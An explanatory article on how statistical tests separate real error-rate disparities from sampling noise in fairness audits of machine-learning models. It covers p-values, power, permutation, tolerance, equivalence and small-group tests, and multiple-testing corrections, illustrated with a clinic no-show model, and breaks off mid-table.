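# False alarms in audits of model bias: how statistical tests separate real disparities from sampling noise

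## Error-rate gaps, sampling noise and false alarms

An audit of model bias compares how a machine-learning model treats different groups of people. The auditor takes cases that were not used to train the model (the audit sample), calculates a measure such as an error rate for each group, and reports the disparity, or gap, between groups. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) lists audits in criminal justice, face analysis, lending, advertising, hiring and health care, and notes that some of them helped to get products withdrawn. But because each gap is measured on a limited number of people, two groups' error rates in a sample will almost never match exactly, even if the model treats both groups identically.

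Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) wrote in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* that investigators compare summary statistics, such as the false positive rates of black and white defendants, but lack the tools to tell whether a discrepancy is systemic or "due to the inherent randomness in the data". Without such tools, they wrote, investigators could not control "the chance of a false alarm". They proposed a test of whether a model treats similar individuals alike, but their complaint also applies to plain comparisons between groups.

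ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared a commercial risk score for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with two years of later arrest records. It found that 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had been scored as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Dastin's Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) cited unnamed insiders who said that an experimental résumé screener at Amazon had marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

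The complaint does not apply equally to these two cases. ProPublica published its false positive rates without a margin of error, but it had well over a thousand non-reoffenders in each group, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The Amazon story contains no error rates, only people's accounts of what the model did, so there is nothing to test statistically.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 reported results were single numbers with no measure of variability. Singh and colleagues suspect that some prominent audits left out uncertainty because their datasets were large. A large dataset makes estimates for the whole sample more precise, but estimates for its smallest groups can still be noisy.

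### The basic concepts in one example

Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments. When the model marks a patient as high risk, the clinic books a second patient into the same slot. If both turn up, one has to wait. An auditor wants to know whether this affects Spanish-speaking patients more than English-speaking ones.

The relevant measure is the **false positive rate**, which is the share of patients the model had marked as high risk among those who turned up. Suppose the audit sample contains 40 Spanish-speaking patients who turned up, of whom the model had marked 17 (42.5%), and 1,000 English-speaking patients who turned up, of whom it had marked 300 (30%). The gap is 12.5 percentage points. The rate excludes patients who missed their appointments, so its denominator is always smaller than the size of the group, sometimes much smaller.

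The **null hypothesis** is the claim that the auditor tries to refute. In the simplest case, it is that the true gap is zero, meaning that the model would mark the same share of both groups over a very long run of patients. An auditor who considers some small gap acceptable can instead use the null that the true gap lies within that tolerance. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null were true, that samples of this size would show a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction. For the clinic, p is about 0.09.

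P-values are often misread. Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, stresses that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot measure how likely that is. A small p-value also does not make a gap important, because with enough patients a gap of half a percentage point would produce one.

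To turn the p-value into a decision, the auditor chooses a **significance level**, written α, before looking at the data, and declares a disparity only if the p-value is no higher than α. The usual choice is 5%. At that level the clinic's auditor, with a p-value of 0.09, would not declare a disparity. Over many audits where the null is true, at most 5% will end in a declaration. Such a declaration is a **false alarm**, or Type I error. This limit holds only if the auditor chooses α before seeing the data. An auditor who sees p = 0.09 and then decides that 10% was a reasonable level all along no longer knows the test's false-alarm rate.

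The opposite error is a **miss**, or Type II error, in which the auditor fails to declare a gap that exists. **Power** is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size. Suppose the model's true false positive rate is 40% for Spanish-speaking patients and 30% for English-speaking ones. With 40 Spanish-speaking and 1,000 English-speaking patients, a test at the 5% level would detect that ten-point gap only about 28% of the time. With 1,000 patients in each group, it would detect the gap more than 99% of the time. Singh and colleagues give 80% as an example of a target for power, and the clinic's audit falls far short of that.

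A test with so little power would probably have come out "not significant" whether or not a serious gap existed, so the clinic's result is no evidence that the model is fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which focuses on small groups, recommends treating a group that the test does not flag as "unresolved" and reporting the power alongside the result.

A **confidence interval** makes the same weakness easy to see. For the clinic, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 28 points. If an auditor drew many fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The clinic's interval includes zero, which is consistent with the test, but it also includes gaps as large as 28 points, which would be very bad for the Spanish-speaking patients. In a similar case from Wang, with groups of 40 and 200 and selection rates of 30% and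 40%, the interval runs from −26 to 6 points. Wang advises gathering more evidence, avoiding confident claims in either direction, and considering whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime.

Wang also warns against the common shortcut of drawing a separate interval for each group and checking whether the two overlap. The uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate uncertainties, because the errors in the two groups partly cancel out. Two intervals can therefore overlap even when a direct test would find a difference. The auditor should instead compute a single interval for the gap.

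Confidence intervals seem to help readers. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people shown intervals made fewer flat claims that an effect did or did not exist, and talked more about how large it might be. Many still overstated how certain it was that the interval contained the true value.

"Calibrated" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A **calibrated test** is one whose real false-alarm rate is no higher than the stated level. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) use the word in this sense in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* when they say that their method lets the investigator "prescribe a Type I error rate". A nominal 5% test may raise false alarms more than 5% of the time if it relies on the most common formula for the uncertainty of a rate, which is unreliable in small samples and for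 rates near 0 or 1.

A **calibrated risk score**, by contrast, matches how often the event happens. Among patients given a 30% chance of missing their appointment by the clinic's model, about 30% miss it, ideally in every group. A model can have this property and still have very unequal false positive rates. COMPAS came close to this, since similar shares of the black and white defendants with higher scores reoffended (63% and 59%), but the false positive rates were far apart. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing pipeline for clinical risk models, keeps the two senses separate. It describes how well calibrated the scores are in each group, but only a separate hypothesis test on the gap in error rates can raise a formal flag.

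### What a ten-point threshold does

Many audits use no statistical test. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, describe the usual practice as comparing one estimate with a fixed threshold, such as the American four-fifths rule for selection rates. They object that this treats a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000.

Suppose the auditor flags any gap of more than ten points, in either direction, and the model's true false positive rate is 30% in both groups. Every flag is then a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is how often the auditor flags a gap.

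The answer depends on the **standard error**, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For a rate p among n people it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.3, that comes to 7.2 points for 40 people and 1.4 points for 1,000. To get the standard error of the gap, the auditor squares the two, adds them and takes the square root:

√(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.3 × 0.7/1,000) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 points.

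A ten-point gap is therefore only about 1.35 standard errors from zero. Chance gaps follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, so about 18% of them are larger than that in either direction, and nearly one audit in five would flag this unbiased model. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, so a ten-point gap is almost five standard errors from zero and a false alarm happens about once in a million audits.

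| People in the smaller group (1,000 in the other) | Standard error of the gap | False alarms under the ten-point rule | Threshold that would give 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.4 points | 18% | 14.5 points |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 4% | 9.4 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.5% | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | about 1 in a million | 4.0 points |

With only 10 people in the smaller group, the rule is more or less a coin toss.

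The false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold depends on the size of the groups and on the error rate itself. If the model wrongly marked 5% of each group instead of 30%, the same rule applied to the same 40 and 1,000 people would give a false alarm only about 1% of the time. Readers need to know the group sizes and the error rate to judge how strong the evidence is when an audit flags a gap over ten points.

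The ten-point rule also fails in large groups, where it can miss real gaps. If the true error rates were 35% and 30%, with 1,000 people in each group, the rule would miss the gap about 99 times in 100, while a test of the zero-gap null at the 5% level would detect it about two times in three. An auditor may have good reasons to disregard a five-point gap, but that is a judgement about how much disparity is acceptable, and the auditor should state it openly as a tolerance.

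Using the tolerance as the threshold for flagging a model can still produce false alarms. If an auditor accepts gaps of up to ten points and a model's true gap is exactly ten, the null hypothesis (that the gap is within the tolerance) is true. But the observed gap will exceed ten points about half the time, because chance raises it as often as it lowers it. The false-alarm rate in this case stays near 50% however many people the auditor adds to the sample. Singh and colleagues avoid this by flagging a model only when the observed gap exceeds the tolerance by a margin that depends on the standard error.

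### Which people the audit speaks about

The clinic's auditor wants to know the true gap in error rates among the patients the model will go on to score, and uses these 1,040 patients to estimate it. The estimate is noisy because another set of patients drawn from the same stream would have given somewhat different rates. Singh and colleagues use the term "target population" for the people an audit is meant to draw conclusions about, and they want auditors to define it before they calculate anything.

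Sometimes, though, the audit covers every case, as when the clinic has complete records for last year. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, argue that if someone observes every unit and asks only how an average differs between two groups, the answer is known and its standard error "should be zero". On this view, an auditor who asks only what the model did to last year's patients needs no test. The model wrongly marked 17 of 40 Spanish-speaking patients and 300 of 1,000 English-speaking ones, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

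Researchers with data on a whole population often still report p-values. This only makes sense if they want to generalize to a wider population, and they seldom say which one. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, argues that a margin of error on the vote count in a presidential election would be pointless because the count itself decides who wins. But a margin of error on the share of women in a complete national registry of cancer cases can be meaningful if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about future cases or other countries. Alexander also looked at 13 medical studies of whole populations that reported p-values or confidence intervals, and only two mentioned a wider population to which the results might apply.

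Most audits of models are closer to the registry than to the election, because the model is still in use and the reader wants to know what it will do next. The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested treating a complete set of legal cases as a sample from a larger population that includes future cases (*How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population rather than a sample?*, 2009). But Gelman (2014) later pointed out that variation among cases within one year differs from variation from year to year. The clinic's standard error of 7.4 points captures only the variation within one year. If the clinic changes its reminder messages, or a bus route closes, next year's gap may move by more than the standard error allows for, and a p-value from a single year of records will make the forecast look more certain than it is.

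Complete records also leave causal questions open, as Abadie and colleagues point out, because the records don't show what would have happened otherwise. For example, nobody observed how long the double-booked patients would have waited in slots of their own.

A sample may also come from the wrong people. If a clinic's records include only patients who booked online, a 95% interval describes only patients who book online. Wang notes that an interval does not correct for a filtered log or a biased sample. Singh and colleagues advise auditors with such samples to state their conclusions about the population they actually sampled. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) lists the population, the exact quantity and the period first among the things an audit report should document.

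### What each error costs

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, describe two mistakes that organisations make. Some retrain a model in response to a gap that is mostly noise, spending resources without making anything fairer. Others dismiss a gap that is real and lasting, so the harm continues. In the paper's simulations, a rule based only on the size of the gap led to both mistakes, raising false alarms in 37% of the cases that called for no action and missing 16% of the cases that called for action.

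At the clinic, a false alarm might lead to a new model that predicts missed appointments less accurately, so that more patients in both groups end up in double-booked slots. If management pays for a repair and later learns that the gap would have vanished in a second sample, it will also trust later audits less, including one that finds a real disparity. When an audit misses a real disparity, management sees no consequences for itself, but the Spanish-speaking patients go on waiting while the report shows no significant disparity.

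For a given test and sample, the auditor can reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other. Tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% would cut false alarms at the clinic to a fifth, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a true ten-point gap from about 28% to about 13%. More patients would help with both errors. If no more are available, the choice of level affects who bears the risk. The customary 5% level strongly favors avoiding false alarms. With 40 Spanish-speaking patients, it limits false alarms to one audit in twenty but lets a ten-point gap go undetected in about seven out of ten. In their simulations, Fan and Wang penalized misses more heavily than false alarms.

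## Theory: testing a single gap between two groups

Suppose the auditor gets more data from a bigger clinic that uses the same type of model. Of the 200 Spanish-speaking patients who turned up for their appointments there, the model had marked 60 (30%) as high risk. Of the 450 English-speaking patients who turned up, it had marked 90 (20%). The 10-point gap is smaller than the 12.5-point gap at the first clinic, but it is based on five times as many Spanish-speaking patients.

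### The two-proportion test

The standard test for two rates measures the gap in standard errors. If the null hypothesis is true and the true gap is zero, both groups share a single rate, and the best estimate of that rate comes from everyone together: 150 marked patients out of 650, or 23.1%. The auditor puts this pooled rate into the formula for the standard error of the gap:

√(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/200 + 1/450)) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

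Statisticians call the gap divided by its standard error z. Here z is about 2.8. On a bell curve, about 0.5% of chance results fall further than that from zero in either direction, so p is about 0.005 and the auditor declares a disparity at the 5% level.

For the confidence interval the auditor no longer assumes that the two rates are equal, so each group keeps its own:

√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/450) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 points.

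The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 3.75, or about 3 to 17 points. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the size of the gap is still very uncertain. Some programs also use this second standard error for the test, which makes it a **Wald test**. Here the Wald test gives a z of 2.7 and a p of 0.008, so the conclusion is the same.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. Clinic records often contain several visits by the same person, and Wang warns that treating these visits as separate evidence makes intervals too narrow. If every patient appeared twice with the same result each time, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √2, and a nominal 5% test would raise false alarms about 17% of the time. Wang advises resampling or comparing people instead of rows, and reporting the number of people.

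### Shuffling the group labels

A **permutation test** replaces the bell curve with a simulation on the auditor's own data. At the bigger clinic it would work like this:

1. Take the 650 patients who turned up and calculate the gap between the language groups, which is 10 points.
2. Shuffle the language labels at random, so that 200 patients get the label "Spanish" and 450 get "English" regardless of what they speak.
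3. Calculate the gap again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 10 points in either direction.

Here the p-value is below 0.01, in line with the z-test. If the labels are irrelevant, every shuffle was as likely as the real arrangement, so the permutation test's false-alarm rate is right at any sample size and for any measure.

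*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two null hypotheses that auditors tend to confuse. The **strong null** is that the two groups have identical distributions of the features the model uses and the outcomes it predicts. The **weak null** is only that one chosen measure, such as an error rate, is the same in both groups. Auditors nearly always care about the weak null. Two groups of patients may differ in age, distance from the clinic and how often they miss appointments, and the model's error rate can still be equal for both. Shuffling the group labels guarantees the false-alarm rate only under the strong null. When only the weak null holds, DiCiccio and colleagues warn, the chance of rejecting it "can be arbitrarily large".

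Their example compares false negative rates, meaning the share of people the model had failed to mark among those for whom the event did happen. There are two groups of 200 people. The event happens to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the model fails to mark 10% of those cases in both groups. The true gap is therefore zero. The false negative rate for group A rests on about 160 people and the one for group B on only about 40, which gives the gap a standard error of

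√(0.1 × 0.9/160 + 0.1 × 0.9/40) ≈ 5.3 points.

When the auditor shuffles the labels of all 400 people, the 200 cases spread out evenly, about 100 to each group. In the shuffled data the standard error is only

√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) ≈ 4.2 points.

Shuffling therefore understates how much the gap varies by chance. A cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, as estimated by shuffling, is only about 1.57 true standard errors, so about 12% of chance gaps exceed it. In simulations by DiCiccio and colleagues, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them 12.2% of the time.

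The mismatch can also make the test too cautious. Suppose the groups have 200 and 800 members, and the event happens to 100 people in each. Shuffling would split the 200 cases about 40 to 160, so the test overestimates how large chance gaps tend to be. The false-alarm rate drops to about 1.4%, but the auditor misses more real disparities.

Studentizing fixes this problem by dividing the real gap by its standard error, and each shuffled gap by the standard error computed from that shuffle, before comparing them. In large samples, the ratio follows the standard bell curve whatever the make-up of the two groups, so the real ratio can be fairly compared with the shuffled ones even when the groups differ in other ways. In the example above, studentizing lowered the false-alarm rate to 4.9%. If there is no formula for the standard error, the auditor can estimate it with a **bootstrap**, by drawing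 many new samples with replacement from each group and measuring how much the gap varies.

Studentizing also makes the auditor less likely to name the wrong group as disadvantaged. Without it, a test can reject the null because results vary more in one group than in the other, and the auditor may then report a disadvantage in whichever direction the sample happened to lean. With it, the chance of such an error is at most half the significance level. The test's guarantee remains exact for the strong null but is only approximate for the weak null, where it improves as the groups grow.

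Auditors who compare a single error rate can avoid this problem more simply by shuffling only the patients who turned up, as the four steps above do. Each of these patients was either marked or not, so the rate describes the whole distribution, and the strong and weak nulls are the same. DiCiccio and colleagues confirm that ordinary shuffling is valid for comparing two such proportions. The problem arises when the auditor shuffles everyone, including the patients who missed their appointments, before calculating the false positive rate.

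### Testing against a tolerance

None of this settles whether the clinic's gap is large enough to matter. Suppose the clinic had decided in advance that it could accept a gap of up to 5 points. The auditor now measures how far the observed gap lies above the tolerance instead of above zero:

z = (10 − 5)/3.75 ≈ 1.33.

Only gaps beyond the tolerance count against this null, so the auditor uses one side of the bell curve, which gives a p of about 0.09. (A gap of more than 5 points in favor of Spanish-speaking patients would also count, but the data are four standard errors away from that.) The sample is therefore convincing evidence of a gap, but not of a gap larger than the tolerance.

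To declare a violation at the 5% level, the auditor would have needed an observed gap of at least 5 + 1.645 × 3.75, or 11.2 points. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, the auditor would need about 700 Spanish-speaking and 1,560 English-speaking patients to have an 80% chance of showing a violation, three and a half times as many as the clinic has.

The null hypothesis is now a range of gaps, so the test no longer has a single false-alarm rate. With the clinic's sample sizes and a rate of 20% for English-speaking patients, the test would wrongly declare a violation in about 0.1% of audits if the true gap were zero, about 1% if it were 2.5 points, and 5% if it were exactly 5 points. The risk is highest at the edge of the tolerance because a larger true gap tends to produce a larger observed gap. An auditor who sets the cut-off to give a 5% false-alarm rate at the edge therefore keeps the rate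 at or below 5% for every gap within the tolerance.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) builds a general test on this principle. The auditor must name the harmful direction beforehand, and the null hypothesis is that the gap lies between zero and the tolerance. The test uses **empirical likelihood** instead of a formula for the standard error. This method measures how much the auditor would have to distort the data to make it fit a given gap.

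The clinic shows how this works. Each of the 200 Spanish-speaking patients starts with an equal weight of 1/200, which gives the observed rate of 30%. Take the English-speaking rate of 20% as fixed for the moment. A gap of exactly 5 points then requires a rate of 25%. The least drastic way to get there is to shrink the weight of each marked patient to 0.25/60, which is 83% of its original value, and to raise the weight of each unmarked patient to 0.75/140, or 107%. Multiplying all 200 of these ratios together gives a number below 1, and the further it is below 1, the worse the fit. Minus twice its natural logarithm is the test statistic:

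−2 × (60 × ln 0.833 + 140 × ln 1.071) ≈ 2.56.

In full, the statistic compares the best fit among tolerable gaps with the best fit among all gaps in the harmful direction. If the observed gap is already within the tolerance, the two fits are the same and the statistic is zero. Now suppose the true gap sits exactly at the edge. Chance puts the observed gap inside the tolerance half the time, so half the time the statistic is zero. The other half of the time it behaves like the square of a standard bell-curve variable, which statisticians call a chi-square with one degree of freedom. Tang and colleagues prove that this is the limit as the sample grows, and write it as

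½χ²₀ + ½χ²₁,

where χ²₀ is simply the value zero.

Under this half-and-half limit, a total false-alarm rate of 5% requires the nonzero half to exceed the cut-off 10% of the time. For a χ²₁ variable, that cut-off is 2.71. The usual chi-square cut-off of 3.84 would give only 2.5% false alarms at the edge and detect fewer violations. Since 2.71 is 1.645 squared, the test agrees with the one-sided z-test in large samples when the comparison rate is known. It has an advantage for measures that are not simple rates, such as costs or waiting times with a few extreme values, because the bell-curve formula can be inaccurate for these in small groups.

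The clinic's test statistic of 2.56 falls just short of the 2.71 threshold, with a p-value of 0.055. The z-test gave 0.09 on the same data. Most of the difference comes from treating the English-speaking rate of 20% as known, although it is an estimate from 450 people. The theorem allows an estimated comparison rate only if its error is negligible next to the ordinary sampling error. The clinic's error is too large for that, so the nominal 5% test would raise false alarms about 8% of the time at the edge, or about 11% with only 200 English-speaking patients. The method is safe when the comparison rate is a fixed benchmark or comes from a vastly larger sample. Tang and colleagues' COMPAS example estimates the comparison rate from white defendants in the same dataset, so its lower bounds for the gap are probably somewhat too high.

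The test also gives a lower bound for the gap, which may be more useful to readers than the verdict. If the bound lies above the tolerance, the auditor has shown a violation. If it lies between zero and the tolerance, the auditor has shown a gap but no violation. If it is zero, the auditor has shown neither. For the clinic, the z-method gives a 95% lower bound of 3.8 points, which is below the tolerance, so the auditor has shown a gap but no violation.

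Tang and colleagues add two more sensitive variants for early-warning screens, where a missed violation may do more harm than a needless alert. Both variants pair the group's members at random and use two statistics. The first is based on the difference within each pair, which averages zero whatever the gap is, because both people belong to the same group. The second is based on the sum of each pair, which reflects the gap. This second statistic counts only when the estimated gap exceeds the tolerance by a statistically significant amount at the 8% level.

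These screens do not keep the false-alarm rate within the 5% limit. With the paper's settings, the rate rises to about 9% for the milder variant and 12.6% for the stronger one when the gap is at the edge of the tolerance. When the gap is well inside the tolerance, their rate stays at 5% however much data the auditor collects, while the main test's rate falls towards zero. False alarms in this second case come only from the within-pair differences, so a model with no gap triggers them as often as one with a small gap.

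For an auditor, the stronger screen seems to have no clear advantage over the main test run at a higher significance level. In large samples, the stronger screen detects a gap two standard errors beyond the tolerance about 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the main test at the 5% level. At a 12.6% level, the main test would detect the same gap 80% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate as the stronger screen at the edge of the tolerance and almost no false alarms deep inside it. An auditor who wants a more sensitive screen can therefore raise α and report the change.

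### Showing that a gap is small

If the test against a tolerance finds no significant violation, that does not by itself show that the model is fair, because a weak test would probably have found nothing even if the model were unfair. The clinic's managers will still be tempted to read the result as "fair". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, describe the general form of this mistake as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

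This mistake appears in published auditing methods. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test the null that every gap is zero and "issue a certificate of fairness" whenever the test fails to reject it. The first clinic, with its 40 Spanish-speaking patients and an interval from −3 to 28 points, would have received a certificate under that rule, and a company could make a certificate more likely by handing over less data.

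Lo, Datta and Salami (2024), in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing*, borrow a method from drug trials. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original, and a trial too small to detect a difference would not show this. These trials therefore start from the null hypothesis that the two products differ by an unacceptable amount, and the maker has to reject it. Lo and colleagues add a test of this kind, with a power calculation, to the fixed thresholds that most fairness software relies on.

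The standard form of such an **equivalence test** is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST, which Schuirmann introduced for drugs in 1987. With a margin of 5 points, the auditor tests the null that the gap is +5 points or more, and separately the null that it is −5 points or less. The model passes only if the auditor rejects both at the 5% level. At most one of the nulls can be true, so the chance of wrongly passing a model is no more than 5%, even with two tests. The auditor can do the same thing more quickly by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end corresponds to a separate 5% test.

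In an equivalence test, the 5% limit applies to how often an auditor clears an unacceptable model, rather than to how often an auditor flags an acceptable one, as in an ordinary test.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, turn this into three verdicts. A model passes if the interval lies entirely within the margin and fails if the interval lies entirely outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which they insist is not a pass and should lead to more data or a next step the auditor fixed in advance. The bigger clinic's 90% interval runs from 3.8 to 16.2 points, so with a margin of 5 points the verdict is insufficient information. A model whose true gap was exactly 5 points would pass about 5% of the time, fail about 5% of the time and get the third verdict the remaining 90% of the time, so the scheme controls both errors but often gives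 no answer.

The chance of passing depends on the sample size. With 200 and 450 patients, even a model that marked exactly 20% of each group could hardly pass, because the 90% interval would be about 11 points wide and the margin spans only 10. Such a model would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of passing. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula gives a lower number, about 790, because it counts only the nearer end of the margin. When the true gap is zero, both ends are equally near, so 790 patients per group would give only a 60% chance of passing.

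Companies that want to pass therefore have a reason to supply more data, whereas under a test of the zero-gap null they benefit from supplying less. As the sample grows, an equivalence test passes a trivial gap with increasing confidence instead of flagging it. Huang and Hooker think the firm should carry the burden of proof in a regulatory audit. But a small firm, or a small group of customers, may never produce enough data for a pass, however fair the model is, so the outcome in these cases depends heavily on how the regulator treats the third verdict.

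Huang and Hooker apply the scheme to annual car insurance premiums that 34 companies in Illinois quoted for the same imaginary driver in 923 zip codes. To compare prices at equal risk, the auditor estimates the gap with a regression, a statistical model that measures the difference between two groups while holding other factors constant. The textbook formula for the standard error treats whatever the regression leaves unexplained as random noise, but a pricing algorithm has no such noise, since the same driver in the same place always gets the same quote. The only randomness is in which cases ended up in the sample. Huang and Hooker therefore use the sandwich estimator, a formula that remains valid in this situation. In the Illinois data, the two formulas differed by up to a factor of 2.6. The textbook standard error was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, so an auditor could not have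 guessed whether it made the test too strict or too lenient.

Huang and Hooker took thresholds for their margin from existing guidance, including a 5% price gap from a Colorado draft regulation. All 34 insurers failed the test. Drivers in zip codes with a non-white majority would have paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in comparably risky zip codes with a white majority. Huang and Hooker present this as an illustration, not a finding against any company, because the data describe places rather than people and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

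### Groups too small for the bell curve

The bell curve is a poor approximation when a group has few members, so Ferrara and colleagues choose a method based on the amount of data. They count favorable and unfavorable decisions in the group and in everyone else, giving four cells. If every cell contains at least 30 people, they use a Wald test. The bigger clinic meets this threshold, with cells of 60, 140, 90 and 360, but the first clinic does not, because the model had marked only 17 of its Spanish-speaking patients.

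For smaller cells they use a Bayesian method. It starts from a **prior**, which describes how plausible each possible set of rates is before the auditor sees any data. By default their prior is flat, so all combinations of rates are equally plausible. The data then make rates that fit the counts more plausible. A computer draws thousands of pairs of rates from this updated distribution and calculates the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of these gaps form a **credible interval**, and the auditor declares a disparity if zero lies outside it. For the first clinic the interval is about −2 to 28 points, almost the same as the ordinary one. It includes zero, so the auditor does not declare a disparity.

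Ferrara and colleagues also calculate in advance how many unfavorable decisions a group of a given size needs before they would declare a disparity. If 30% of decisions in the whole population are unfavorable, a group of ten needs at least six. If 90% are unfavorable, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavorable decisions. In a smaller group, no result would count as evidence of disadvantage. Even a model that refused all 34 members of a group would not be flagged, because an unbiased model with a 90% refusal rate would do the same almost 3% of the time. They call this minimum group size the **resolution limit**. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range below it a "no-power zone". An auditor can look up the limit before collecting any data and drop, merge or enlarge groups that are too small to show a disparity.

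These figures can be compared with exact binomial probabilities, which don't require a normal approximation or a prior. The calculation assumes that the rest of the population is so large that its rate is known. If the true rate of unfavorable decisions is 90%, the chance that all 35 members get one is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.503%. A two-sided 5% test allows only 2.5% on each side, so a strict exact test would require 36 people instead of 35.

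With ten people and a true rate of 30%, the Bayesian method has a false-alarm rate of about 7.6%, above its nominal level of 5%. It declares a disparity against the group if six or more of the ten decisions are unfavorable, which happens by chance 4.7% of the time, nearly twice the 2.5% that the upper side of the test should allow. A strict exact test would require seven. The Bayesian method also declares a disparity in the group's favor if none of the decisions is unfavorable, which happens by chance 2.8% of the time.

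| Unfavorable decisions in the population | Needed in a group of ten | Chance of that many or more with no gap | False-alarm rate, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 8 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 9 | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The actual false-alarm rate jumps because ten people can produce only eleven different results, and the cut-off has to fall between two of them. The flat prior also makes the rule more lenient. It has the same effect as calculating the exact p-value after adding one person to the group whose decision matches the direction of the existing evidence. That extra person makes little difference in a group of 1,000 but can change the verdict in a group of ten.

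A Bayesian interval does not guarantee a false-alarm rate, although Ferrara and colleagues describe theirs as "calibrated for any sample size". A 95% credible interval contains the true rate 95% of the time when averaged over the prior distribution of rates. But an auditor is testing one model with one true rate, and at that rate the interval's coverage may be higher or lower than 95%. The Wald test used for the larger cells also lacks an exact guarantee, because its false-alarm rate only approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. In a contested audit, the two sides could also dispute the prior. Ferrara and colleagues let auditors put earlier results or expert knowledge into it, and a company could argue for a prior that makes large gaps implausible. As with the significance level, the two sides would have to agree on the prior before anyone looks at the data.

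An auditor who needs a strict limit on false alarms can use the exact test, whose false-alarm rate never exceeds its nominal level. But with ten people and a population rate of 30%, that rate is only about 1%, well below the 5% allowed. If the group's true rate were 60%, twice that of the population, the exact test would detect the disparity about 38% of the time and the Bayesian rule about 63%. An auditor who tests many small groups at once needs even stricter cut-offs.

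## Theory: testing many subgroups, and testing repeatedly

So far the auditor has tested one gap, once. Suppose the clinic's auditor now sorts patients by four languages, two sexes and six age bands. That makes 48 intersectional subgroups to compare with a benchmark, such as a false positive rate of 30%. If the model has exactly that rate in all 48, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the auditor should expect 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false flags. The subgroups have no patients in common, so the tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false flag is

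1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.91.

An auditor who looks at all 48 rates and tests only the worst has the same problem, because the most extreme of 48 fair groups has a p-value below 0.05 about 91% of the time. Adding broader groups, such as all women or all Spanish speakers over 65, raises the number of tests to 104, and adding a second error measure doubles it.

Combining the groups into one score doesn't remove the false alarms. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a metric that compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, tests whether the disparity is distinguishable from sampling noise, and averages the results over all the subgroups. With an ordinary 95% interval for each, two or three of the clinic's 48 fair groups would still add to the score by chance.

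### Correcting for many tests

The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests in an audit. The **Bonferroni correction** keeps it at or below α by running each of the m tests at level α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × α/m = α, however much the groups overlap.

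For 48 subgroups, the significance level for each test falls to about 0.1%, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 3.28 standard errors. In a subgroup with 100 patients who turned up, the model's rate would have to differ from the 30% benchmark by 15 percentage points, instead of 9, to be flagged. If the true rate there were 42%, the auditor's chance of detecting the disparity would drop from about 73% to 27%.

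The **false discovery rate** is a more lenient standard. It is the expected share of flagged groups that the auditor flagged wrongly, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. Benjamini and Hochberg published a way to control it in 1995, and Tang and colleagues set out the steps for an audit:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is no higher than k × α/m.
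3. Flag the groups with the k smallest p-values.

Here are both corrections at the 5% level, for five groups:

| Group | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
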